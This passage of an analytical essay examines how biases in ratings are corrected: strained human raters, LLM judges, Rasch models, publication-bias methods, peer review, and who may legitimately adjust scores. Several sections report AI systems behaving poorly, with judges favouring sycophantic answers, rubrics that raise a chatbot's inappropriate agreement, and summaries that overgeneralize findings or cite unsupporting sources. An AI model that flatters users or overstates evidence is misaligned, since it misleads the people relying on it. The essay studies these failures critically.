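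### Labels that depend on the rater's state

The raters' working conditions may also affect their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who spend weeks reading about violence or self-harm, often for low pay, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that such strain changed the labels used to train any particular chatbot.

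Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose the more comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. The overall share of labels favoring that answer rises by 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent in the earlier example. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't reduce this shift. Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

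Developers commonly test a reward model on labels they held back from training. If the same strained raters supplied those labels, a reward model that has learned their bias will pass. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose auditing the chatbot's answers to 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and ambiguous safety risks. They expect a chatbot trained on labels affected by strain to be quicker to validate distressed users and slower to suggest help, but to behave normally on neutral questions. A chatbot deliberately designed to be comforting could show the same pattern, so the audit can't identify the cause.

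A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning the same pairs of answers to raters at the start and end of a shift. Even if the labels clearly differed, the developer would still have to decide which to use. A tired, upset rater may be worse at noticing that an answer omits a crisis line, but better at recognizing what a user in the same state wants to hear. Limiting raters' exposure and giving them breaks and support is easier to justify than reweighting their labels, and raters would benefit whether or not the hypothesis is true.

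### Is the judge less biased than the people?

Horter and colleagues note that language models absorb human cognitive biases in training, but expect the models to be better at recognizing a bias than at avoiding it. That seems plausible for textbook puzzles, but the evidence on flattery suggests otherwise. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the sycophantic rewrite about half the time, while three commercial language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. Using those judges to correct human labels for flattery would probably make the labels worse.

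Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the main hypotheses and tests before having twelve language models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation doesn't change if a judge takes 189 points off every essay, so it doesn't measure harshness. On the English essays, the judges' average scores varied 8 to 15 times as much as those of trained human raters.

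A uniformly harsh judge does no damage when it compares two answers, since both lose the same amount. Harshness matters when the developer applies a fixed threshold to each answer's score. With the CogBias settings, a judge that became slightly more suspicious, raising $D$ from 0.35 to 0.45, would cut a label's weight from 0.82 to 0.18. Model updates can cause larger shifts. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the Portuguese essay scores by 133 points, although the essays hadn't changed.

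The evidence on halo effects is less clear. Sunkavalli's planned comparison, which set AI judges' scores on Portuguese essays against people's scores on English ones, suggested that the judges show at least as much halo as trained people. When judges and people rated the same English essays on the same traits, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every judge. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Asking the judge about each trait in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

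Asking an AI judge to score the same essay repeatedly made its average score more stable but not accurate, just as more ratings make a biased hotel score look more reliable. Having people score 30 to 100 essays, then subtracting the judge's average error from its scores, reduced the typical error from 191 points to about 160. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before this correction. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent but wrongly passed 16 percent. Grading an essay is a different task from spotting a biased preference, so these figures don't apply directly to preference labels. Still, they are a reason for developers to check a judge against careful human work before using it and after every update.

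### Rater models from educational testing

Examination boards have long had to deal with graders who are too strict or too generous. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to people's ratings of AI output. For a rating on a scale of 1 to 7, it assumes that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } m)}{P(\text{score } m-1)} = q - d - h - t_m,$$

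where $q$ is the quality of the output, $d$ is the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, and $h$ is the rater's harshness. The step $t_m$ shows how readily that rater moves from one score to the next, which allows for people who rarely leave the middle of the scale. If raters overlap enough, the model can separate a poor summary from a harsh rater.

The analysis used 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected for AI-written and human-written summaries of 639 news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. A model called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries.

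The new ranking is weak evidence that the raw scores misranked the systems. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's score for that article. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model separately for each system because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically put the systems on the same scale. They call the study a proof of concept. The method is more dependable for finding raters who need attention, such as one who was unusually harsh and mainly used the middle of the scale.

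A rater model also can't detect a bias that everyone shares. It measures each person's harshness relative to the others, so if all fifteen raters overvalue long summaries, the model will count length as quality. Horter and colleagues' method can catch shared errors, but only by relying on the judge's opinion of what counts as an error. If harshness is the only concern, asking people to choose between two answers is simpler, because a strict rater is equally strict with both.

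### Better labels from the start

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe good design of the rating process as the first defence against rater effects. Large testing companies train and monitor their graders, and some research has found few large effects among them. AI developers often hire temporary crowdworkers instead. Improving the rating process is expensive, which is why statistical correction is tempting.

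Some evidence suggests that collecting labels carefully makes them less dependent on style. Wang and colleagues compared their models' predictions with three kinds of labels, before and after adjusting for length and formatting. The adjustment made a large difference for Chatbot Arena's votes and GPT-4's labels, but hardly any for HelpSteer2, in which trained people followed guidelines and several had to agree. This result doesn't separate the effects of training, guidelines and agreement. HelpSteer2 is also small, with only about 7,000 comparisons, while another set in the same study has 800,000.

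Community Alignment's small preference for agreement also suggests that how developers collect labels matters, though this dataset differs from the other two in its people, answers and instructions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistake in the prompt. They propose having other people rate the answers. A developer could easily test this by randomly sending half the prompts to somebody else for rating and comparing the labels.

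Written rubrics can remove a bias or introduce one. Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that use AI judges. One instructs the judge to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise, while the other only has it pick the answer people would prefer. Answer length strongly affected scores on the second benchmark but had much less effect on the first. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that rubrics emphasizing values such as empathy and supportiveness made a small chatbot more sycophantic. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than with rubrics that played those values down. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. A rubric should therefore specify when a supportive answer ought to disagree, and the developer should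 test the rubric on users' false claims before training.

For questions with checkable answers, a developer can have experts label a small random sample and keep a correction only if it brings the reward model closer to the experts' labels. The developer can also use the sample to detect when a new version of the judge has changed the weights. Expert labels are a weaker standard on matters of taste, because a panel of poets may want something different from the person who asked for a birthday verse. Collecting labels more carefully can still remove the effects of answer order, fatigue and unclear instructions, without anyone deciding which verse that person should like.

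## Correcting bias when summarizing scientific evidence

A summary of scientific evidence has a more clearly defined quantity to estimate than a summary of hotel reviews, because a large enough experiment could measure, for example, how much a pill improves memory. Statisticians have spent decades trying to correct bias in published research, and they have recently checked some of those corrections against large new experiments.

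### How publication bias inflates an effect

Suppose a pill adds 2 points to scores on a memory test, where people's scores have a standard deviation of 10. A hundred teams each give the pill to 50 people and a placebo to 50 others. Chance typically shifts each team's estimate by about 2 points, so a team needs a result of about 3.9 points to reach statistical significance. About 17 teams get one. If journals publish only those 17 studies, the average published effect is 5 points, and the usual 95 percent interval around that average runs from 4.0 to 5.9. The published average is two and a half times the true effect, even if every team honestly reported what it found.

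Real journals do publish some disappointing results. Suppose they publish every significant result in the pill's favour and one in five of the rest. Readers then see about 17 significant studies, which average 5 points, and about 17 others, which average 1.4. The overall average is 3.2. A statistician who knew how strongly journals favoured significant results could count each of the others five times and recover the true 2 points. The answer depends on the ratio the statistician assumes:

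| How many times likelier a significant result is to be published | Corrected effect of the pill |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 3.2 points |
| 2 | 2.6 points |
| 5 (the true ratio here) | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points |
| Infinitely many | 1.4 points |

Researchers usually don't know this ratio because the missing studies were never published. Most correction methods use the published studies to estimate what is missing.

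### Inferring the missing studies

Trim-and-fill starts by plotting each study's result against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of the large ones, forming a funnel. If journals have rejected small studies with weak results, one side of the funnel is thin. The method sets aside the surplus studies on the fuller side, estimates the centre from the rest, then puts the surplus back and adds a mirror image of each. This assumes that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies had the least favourable results.

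PET and PEESE are regression methods that use the fact that a small study needs a larger effect to reach significance. PET fits a straight line,

$$\text{estimate}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{SE}_i + \text{error}_i,$$

where SE is the study's standard error. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the predicted result of a study so large that it has no sampling error. PEESE does the same with the squared standard error. Analysts usually report PEESE if PET finds an effect distinguishable from zero, and PET if it doesn't.

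The choice between PET and PEESE can matter a lot. In the earlier example, where journals publish only significant results, some teams might also test 800 people per group. Their standard error would be 0.5 points, so nearly all of them would reach significance, and their published results would average 2.0. The smaller studies, with a standard error of 2, would still average 5.0. A PET line through those two averages has an intercept of 1.0, half the true effect, while PEESE gives 1.8. Both methods also assume that small studies would find the same effect as large ones if journals published everything. But small studies may find larger effects even then, because a small trial may deliver a therapy more carefully, and researchers who expect a large effect may plan a small study.

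Selection models represent how a study's results affect its chance of being published. A common version estimates the average true effect, how much the effect varies between studies, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published relative to a significant one. The analyst finds the values that best explain the pattern of published results, such as a suspicious cluster of estimates just past the significance threshold. The analyst usually assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that the chance of publication depends only on which side of the threshold a result falls. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, show how to estimate publication probabilities from either systematic replications or a collection of published studies, and how to use them to correct individual estimates. Because the answer is sensitive to the assumptions,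 *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) relays advice to use selection models to explore different degrees of bias, not to produce a single corrected figure.

Bayesian model averaging avoids choosing one method. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, fits a set of models, some with publication bias and some without, and combines their answers:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_k P(M_k \mid \text{data})\,\hat\theta_k.$$

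Here $\hat\theta_k$ is the effect estimated under model $M_k$, and the model's weight depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the data. If three models give estimates of 5, 3 and 2 points for the pill's effect, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the combined estimate is 2.9. According to the same overview, a version that includes both selection models and PET-PEESE did better than earlier methods in cases where a gold standard was available. Averaging protects an analyst who would have picked the wrong model from the set, but it can't help much if none of the models resembles what the journals and researchers did.

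The methods can give very different corrections for the same studies. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) starts from an uncorrected average effect of −0.140. A selection model changed this figure much less than PEESE did, and the selection model's test couldn't rule out that there was no publication bias. An AI system that ran only one of these methods would report a precise correction without indicating that another standard method gives a different one.

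### Checking corrections against large replications

In a multi-laboratory replication, many teams repeat one experiment under a shared, preregistered plan and publish the result whatever it is. This makes it a good external standard for a meta-analysis of the same effect. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, matched 17 psychological meta-analyses with such replications. The version published in 2020 kept 15 pairs. The two results differed significantly in 12 of them, and on average the meta-analyses found effects almost three times as large. Three bias-correction methods (trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model) did little to reduce the difference.

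The gap that remains between meta-analyses and replications after correction shows that the corrections don't work only if publication bias caused it, as Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) point out in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. If the replications measured a somewhat different effect, even a perfect correction for publication bias would leave a gap.

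To test this, they discarded every significant result in the expected direction and averaged the rest. In the pill example, this worst case gives 1.4 points, which is below the true effect. Across the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations. In 8 of the 13, the worst-case figure was still higher than the replication's, so a preference for significant results can't be the whole explanation, however strong it was.

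That doesn't rule out other biases in the published literature. The calculation assumes that journals don't choose among nonsignificant results, though an editor may well prefer a result that almost reached significance to one that shows no effect. Researchers who try several analyses and report the most favourable can also inflate results that never reach significance. But some of the gap may be real. One of the replicated experiments originally asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim, and tested whether this made them more willing to meet one in real life. Of the 35 replication sites, 34 kept Muslims as the outgroup, although the sites were in nine countries and prejudice against Muslims probably differs among them. The effect under conditions chosen to suit the participants and the effect under one standard procedure may both be true effects, of different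 sizes, so even here an aggregator needs to state which one it is estimating.

Meta-analyses were also useful for telling which effects were larger. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with those from the replications, though with only 15 pairs the interval runs from 0.32 to 0.90. Inflated estimates may therefore be a decent guide to which of two interventions works better, but they are a poor guide to whether an intervention is worth its cost.

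A newer comparison suggests that corrections do better with information from outside the meta-analysis. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used published studies to predict the results of two replications of research on infants. ManyBabies 1 tested whether babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them, and ManyBabies 4 tested whether they prefer a character who helps others to one who hinders them. Earlier research on developmental psychology had estimated that favourable significant results were 4.7 times as likely as others to be published, so Li and colleagues gave studies with other results 4.7 times the weight, as in the pill example.

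For the speech experiment, using the outside figure reduced the gap between the meta-analysis and the replication from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.06. A selection model fitted to the same published studies would have widened the gap, because it raised the estimate from 0.69 to 0.92. For the helping experiment, the outside figure reduced the gap only from 0.30 to 0.24, and the selection model again widened it slightly.

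Li and colleagues recommend correcting for publication bias by default when forecasting a replication. That seems reasonable for forecasts, where an uncorrected number is also a guess, but the evidence comes from only two replications, and only one of them shows a large improvement. The 4.7 comes from a handful of meta-analyses. The researchers made their forecasts after the replications had finished, although the lead author worked without seeing the results. Adjusting for differences such as the babies' age and language also raised the average error of the individual forecasts for the speech experiment from 0.28 to 0.49.

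### Adjusting for bias or rating its risk

Publication bias affects which studies readers see. Individual studies can also be biased, for example if doctors steer healthier patients toward the new drug. The two main ways researchers handle bias within a study are to adjust its numbers or to leave them unchanged and report how far to trust them.

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, changed the numbers. They reanalysed an appraisal of a treatment in antenatal care for Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence, which advises on what the health service should pay for. The eight comparative studies included only one randomized trial, and many of the others compared treated women with women from an earlier period. Experts judged how large each study's biases were likely to be and how unsure they were. If a study's result is $y$ with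 variance $s^2$, and the experts expect a bias of $m$ with variance $v$, then

$$\text{adjusted result} = y - m, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{s^2 + v}.$$

Suppose a study finds a benefit of 5 points with a variance of 1, and experts estimate that bias added 2 points, with a variance of 4. The corrected benefit is 3 points with a variance of 5, so the study's weight falls from 1 to 0.2. Doubtful studies therefore stay in the analysis but count for less.

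Turner and colleagues report that adjustment in the antenatal case moved the combined estimate about 10 percent further from zero and almost tripled its variance. The interval around the estimate therefore became about 1.7 times as wide. The wider interval may be the more valuable result, because a 10 percent shift would seldom change a decision, whereas an interval that is much too narrow can make weak evidence look conclusive. The case also shows that correcting for bias doesn't always make an effect smaller.

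Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of health research, asks its reviewers to rate each trial's risk of bias and report it beside the result. They judge several aspects separately, such as whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get and whether patients knew what they were taking. Reviewers can then repeat the analysis without the trials at highest risk of bias, or lower their stated confidence in the conclusion.

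Cochrane advises against giving each trial a single quality score. In 1999, Jüni and colleagues rated one set of trials on preventing blood clots with 25 different quality scales, according to lecture slides from the University of Bristol. Whether the higher-rated trials seemed to favour the treatment depended on the scale. If a synthesis had weighted the trials by such a score, whoever designed the scale would have partly determined the result.

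The case for ratings is that experts can often spot a flaw without knowing how much it mattered. *Agreement between data based and opinion based predictions* describes a test in which assessors compared the two trials in a meta-analysis with the highest and lowest bias estimates from a statistical model. They called the two equally biased in 68 percent of cases. When they did pick one, their agreement with the model was highest on whether staff could foresee the next treatment, but still only 79 percent. The model can be wrong too, but people who can't reliably rank the two extremes will struggle to estimate the size of the bias in each trial. This is a serious problem for Turner's approach, because a correction makes a result less accurate when the correction's own error is larger than the bias.

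The case for adjustment is that a health official who reads "benefit of 5 points, high risk of bias" still has to decide whether to pay for the treatment. The official will either take the 5 at face value, ignore the study or make a private adjustment that nobody can check. Turner's method lets others inspect that judgement. It seems best suited to decisions that can't wait for better trials, provided the unadjusted result is printed next to the adjusted one. Risk-of-bias ratings are the safer default for a review that thousands of people will use for different purposes.

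### Peer review as a set of evaluations

Journals and conferences also aggregate judgements when they combine reviewers' scores. A reviewer who gives low scores may be harsh or may have received weak papers. If each conference reviewer gets six papers, and the papers' merits have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average merit of a batch will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. An organizer who subtracted each reviewer's apparent leniency would therefore penalize some papers for being in a strong batch. The rater models that examination boards use have the same problem when graders have marked too few of the same scripts.

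Reviewers share a bias toward prestigious authors, and an experiment can measure it. Huber and colleagues, in *Nobel and novice* (2022), sent out a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher, and randomly varied which name, if any, reviewers saw. Only 23 percent recommended rejection when they saw the laureate's name, compared with 48 percent when they saw no name and 65 percent when they saw the junior researcher's. An author's record might be weak evidence about things a referee can't check, such as care in handling data, but it can hardly justify a gap of 42 percentage points over the same manuscript. Hiding names is simpler than estimating how much to take off a famous author's score, though reviewers can sometimes guess who wrote a paper or find it online.

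Conformity was less of a problem in peer review at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, than in the voting experiments on news sites. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomized trial there with 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers. After the reviewers had written their own reviews, the organizers arranged for either a more positive or a more negative reviewer to open the discussion. The researchers found no evidence that the opener's opinion affected whether the conference accepted the paper. A likely reason is that reviewers had already committed to a view, while people reading comments online see the scores before forming one. The trial tested only the influence of whoever spoke first, so reviewers may still have deferred to a confident or senior colleague later.

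The statistician Weijie Su proposed a correction in 2021 that uses information from authors. In the isotonic mechanism, an author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst. The conference then replaces the average review scores $y_i$ with the closest scores $r_i$ that respect the ranking:

$$\min_r \sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_n.$$

Suppose reviewers give an author's three papers 5, 7 and 4, in the author's own order of merit. The first two scores contradict the ranking, so the mechanism changes both to 6 and leaves the 4. Su proved that honest ranking is an author's best strategy under certain conditions. One is that extra points become more valuable to the author, or at least no less valuable, as a paper's score rises. Acceptance doesn't always work like that. If the conference accepts papers scoring 6.5 or more, the honest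 ranking costs this author an acceptance, because the paper with a 7 falls to 6. (The author has to submit the ranking before seeing the scores, which makes such a loss hard to foresee.)

Su and colleagues tested the mechanism on 1,342 rankings from ICML 2023, covering 2,592 submissions, without using it for decisions. The adjusted scores were closer than the raw scores to the average that many reviewers would give each paper. The mechanism therefore reduces the noise from having only a few reviewers. But if all reviewers overrate fashionable topics, that average is inflated too, and the mechanism will mostly estimate the inflated average more accurately.

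### How AI summaries overstate research

An AI summary of research can introduce a bias that the studies don't have. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity to make a claim about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present ("reduced" to "reduces"), and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial's finding that some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder improved after therapy could become "patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from therapy".

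Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such general conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained at least one when the model was asked only for a summary, and when it was also told to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
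| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made five of these six models worse. But setting the models to their least random output cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries and found that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to generalize. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 40 percent of expert summaries generalized, the same ratio would mean that 76 percent of AI summaries did, a little less than twice as many.

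The study measures how faithful summaries are to the original, not whether their claims are true. Other research may justify some of the broader claims, and a change of tense can be harmless. The models tested are also old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because developers can apply it to any new model. The finding that newer models weren't automatically more careful also remains relevant.

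*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by testing how people and models interpret such claims. The study showed research conclusions with different wording to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople thought that unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" applied more widely and were more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. This suggests why the broader wording matters, although the study didn't replicate the summary experiment. A scientist may write "statins reduce" and expect colleagues to infer the limits, but lay readers are less likely to infer them.

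A faithful summary of an overconfident abstract will also be overconfident, and papers may be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) counted hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and found that they fell by 22.8 percent after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. This is consistent with AI writing tools removing hedges, but other changes in the field could also explain the drop.

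### Trials and guidance in 2026

AI summaries have done well in some recent comparisons with human ones. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which experts preferred literature reviews by the AI system OpenScholar to those by doctoral students and postdocs. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* scored AI summaries of prostate cancer research as 88.9 percent faithful and expert-written lay summaries as 61.6 percent. But that comparison included only ten AI summaries, and the human ones covered different papers and were written for a different audience. Experts who explain background to the public add statements that aren't in the paper, and a faithfulness test may mark them down for it.

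Other evidence is less favorable. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that ChatGPT captured the main points as well as people did but made worse errors. ChatGPT also commented more often on a study's quality, sometimes inaccurately, which is worrying for anyone who wants an AI to judge bias. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, cite a test of 14 models that search the literature and write reports with references. More than 94 percent of the links worked, but the sources supported the sentences citing them in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model.

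Spitale and Germani worry most about good summaries that people reuse for another purpose. A summary that helps a researcher decide whether to read a paper can safely leave out the patients' ages, but it may later be used in a treatment guideline, where the ages matter. They admit that nobody has yet traced an AI summary being reused this way. They also give the best counterargument, which is that people without a compressed summary would often read nothing. This is a good defence of leaving details out, but a much weaker defence of changing "some patients" to "patients", since the accurate version is only one word longer.

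In a joint statement led by Flemyng (2025), four organizations that produce systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) hold a review's authors responsible for any AI they use. Authors must justify using AI, keep it under human oversight and disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings. The statement also suggests AI as a second reader when one person screens abstracts, since a person screening alone has an estimated 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

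Flemyng (2026), in *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools*, says that reviewers who use any tool based on a language model should either have people check its output or test the tool within the review. There is no agreement yet on how well these tools must perform, so Cochrane set its own limits for a study comparing AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 review updates. It will drop a tool that finds fewer than 80 percent of relevant studies or makes major errors in more than 3 percent of the data it extracts. Cochrane chose two tools from 48 submissions for the study and expected results in late 2026.

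These limits suit tasks with a right answer, such as checking whether a trial had 212 patients. Judgments of bias are harder to check because human experts disagree about them. Guyatt (2026) writes in *GRADE Meets AI* that no AI tool for tasks such as rating the risk of bias and the certainty of evidence is yet trustworthy, affordable and easy enough for widespread use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was similarly cautious in peer review for its 2026 conference. It added an AI-written review to the human ones but had it give no score. It also used AI to summarize the reviewers' discussions for senior committee members, who still made the decisions.

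### Whether an AI should adjust, flag or report

An aggregator should report each study's findings and limits before it tries to correct for bias. If a trial tested a drug for six weeks in men over 60, a summary that leaves out those details changes the finding. The aggregator can take them from the paper without estimating any bias, and including them guards against the overgeneralization that Peters and Chin-Yee measured.

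An AI should also flag known risks of bias, such as a literature made up of small studies that nearly all succeeded. It should identify the warning's source and link to the supporting passage. If a model changes "reduces" to "may reduce" to account for possible publication bias without saying so, readers can't tell whether the doubt came from the investigators or the model.

Replacing the published average with a single adjusted figure is harder to justify, because the corrections often disagree and fitted selection models moved the estimate in the wrong direction in both of the infant replications. But giving only the published average is also a poor choice, since such averages have been almost three times too high. An AI can give the published figure and then show how it changes under stated assumptions, preferably using a severity of bias estimated from other research in the same field.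 If a large preregistered replication exists, the AI should put its result next to the meta-analysis and explain any differences in who took part and what they did. For the memory pill, it could report that published studies show an average gain of 3.2 points, that the gain would be about 2 points if journals were five times as likely to publish favourable significant results as other results, and that the studies without favourable significant results average 1.4 points.

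## Who may choose the correction

A guest who knows some statistics might work out that the invented hotel's 4.3 should be 4.0. She can say so in her own review, but she may not change the site's score herself, even if she is right. The site's operator can change it, but that doesn't settle whether the operator is entitled to. A correction affects the travellers who rely on the score, the guests whose ratings it reweights and the owner whose income depends on it, and they can reasonably ask for more than accuracy.

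### Correcting people for their own good

Epistemic paternalism means shaping the information people receive, without consulting them, so that they form truer beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. Judges, for example, keep some evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's old convictions, because they expect the jurors to reach a truer verdict without it. This breaks a plausible-sounding norm that Goldman considered, quoted in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* (2025), that someone who controls evidence relevant to another person's question should provide all of it that they can easily share.

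Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends such interference more generally. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are prone to biases that lead them to false beliefs.
2. They also overestimate their own reasoning, so each of them sees why others need help but not why they need it themselves.
3. People will therefore tend not to use a corrective that somebody merely offers them.
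4. So others are sometimes justified in imposing one without asking.

The first two premises have good support. The students who watched the Belgian teacher, for example, mostly denied the halo effect that had shaped their ratings. The third premise implies that a switch marked "correct for bias" would appeal mainly to people who already distrust the score, which also seems likely.

The step to the conclusion is much weaker, because operators are people too. If we all overrate our own reasoning, operators will overrate their estimates of the guests' bias, and will see the guests' need for correction more easily than their own. The argument therefore counts against letting anyone adjust scores hotel by hotel at their own discretion. It fits a fixed rule better, particularly one that also binds the operator.

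Another objection is that interference fails to respect people even when it works. Grill argues in *Respect for what* that respecting someone's will means respecting both their choices and their preferences, with some priority for informed and coherent preferences. A traveller has such a preference if she would want the corrected score once she understood how the site collects ratings. But if she asks for the plain average, that choice also deserves some respect. On this view, the operator has reason to show the corrected score and not to hide the plain average.

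An operator can justify many corrections without the paternalist's argument. A traveller who relies on the 4.3 isn't reasoning badly, because she can't know whom the front desk asked for reviews. Telling her is no more paternalistic than publishing a weather forecast. The operator needs the argument only if it withholds the 4.3 because it thinks she would misuse it. The argument also can't justify reweighting the guests' ratings, because that does nothing for the guests' own beliefs. The operator has to justify reweighting by its benefit to readers.

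An operator may also want to exclude an evaluation that contains no mistake. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that a morality that only adds up satisfaction can't distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging the same person's sadism. He argues that some preferences are so perverse that they lose any claim to respect. Suppose a guest gives a hotel one star because of the receptionist's race. If the target is the average opinion of guests, the rating accurately reports one opinion. A site can still refuse to count it on moral grounds, but shouldn't present the exclusion as a statistical correction. The site should also keep its list of such grounds short and public, because an operator could call any opinion it dislikes perverse.

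### Five tests

Hardly anyone objects to judges withholding evidence from juries, because judges are trained, have no stake in the verdict, and follow published rules of evidence. The losing side can also appeal, and in a democracy the public has some influence over the rules through the legislature. These reasons suggest five tests for an aggregator: competence, freedom from conflicts of interest, published rules, a way to contest the result, and a say for those affected.

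Competence means having evidence, preferably from the same site, that the correction reduces error, and a way to notice when it stops doing so. Even a well-intentioned operator makes a hotel's rating less accurate if it subtracts more than twice the true bias.

Conflicts of interest matter because more than one correction is often defensible. Dai and colleagues considered two explanations for falling Yelp ratings, and an old restaurant's score differed by 0.38 stars depending on which explanation they assumed. An operator that gains from one of those scores could choose it in good conscience, and outsiders would find it hard to prove anything was wrong.

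Publishing the correction rule lets outsiders check that the operator treats competitors alike. Publishing the rule works best if the operator does it before anyone knows whom the rule will help. It also stops readers from discounting a score for a bias that the site has already corrected.

A correction that is right on average can be wrong for some hotels, as it was for about 23 percent in the earlier example. The owner of such a hotel may know why, perhaps because the front desk never chooses which guests to ask for reviews. An owner's appeal is useful only if it can change the hotel's score and someone other than the rule's author decides it.

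The last test concerns questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether a beautiful lobby should count toward a restaurant's score. The people affected should have some influence over the answers but not a veto, because every owner with an inflated rating would use it.

How strictly to apply the tests depends on what is at stake. An aggregator can shuffle the order of two chatbot answers without a public hearing, but silently lowering a hotel's score might pass the test of competence and fail the other four.

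### The candidates

A platform that earns from bookings usually knows the most about bias in its reviews, because it can see which guests left no review and can run experiments. But high ratings probably help it sell rooms, so a correction that lowers its scores is more believable than one that raises them. Even a correction that lowers scores might favour the hotels that pay the platform more, by lowering their scores less. An outside auditor with access to the data could check for this.

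A model developer has a similar advantage, and fewer people check its work. When it reweights preference labels, it affects everyone who uses the chatbot, but users see no score they could dispute. The developer can at least publish which tendencies it treats as errors and let outsiders test the resulting model for them.

The French culture ministry doesn't sell chatbots, but the French government presumably wants French companies to do well. Compar:IA's style adjustment moved a model from the French company Mistral from 2nd place to 28th, which is mild evidence that the rule wasn't chosen out of national pride. The ministry also answers to voters, although few of them vote based on how a ranking adjusts for bold text.

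Regulators can require honesty, but it is a problem if they decide what is true. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed treating some undisclosed steering of AI outputs as deception. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, partly because it would make the Commission "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate". That objection is much stronger against a regulator that sets a hotel's score than against one that requires the score to be labeled truthfully.

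A professional body is well suited to choosing corrections on questions where its members have expertise. Cochrane, for example, set error limits for AI tools before its own trial of them. But members of a profession may all overlook the same thing. Researchers might all care about survival when patients care more about pain, so a professional body needs people from outside the profession when it chooses a target quantity.

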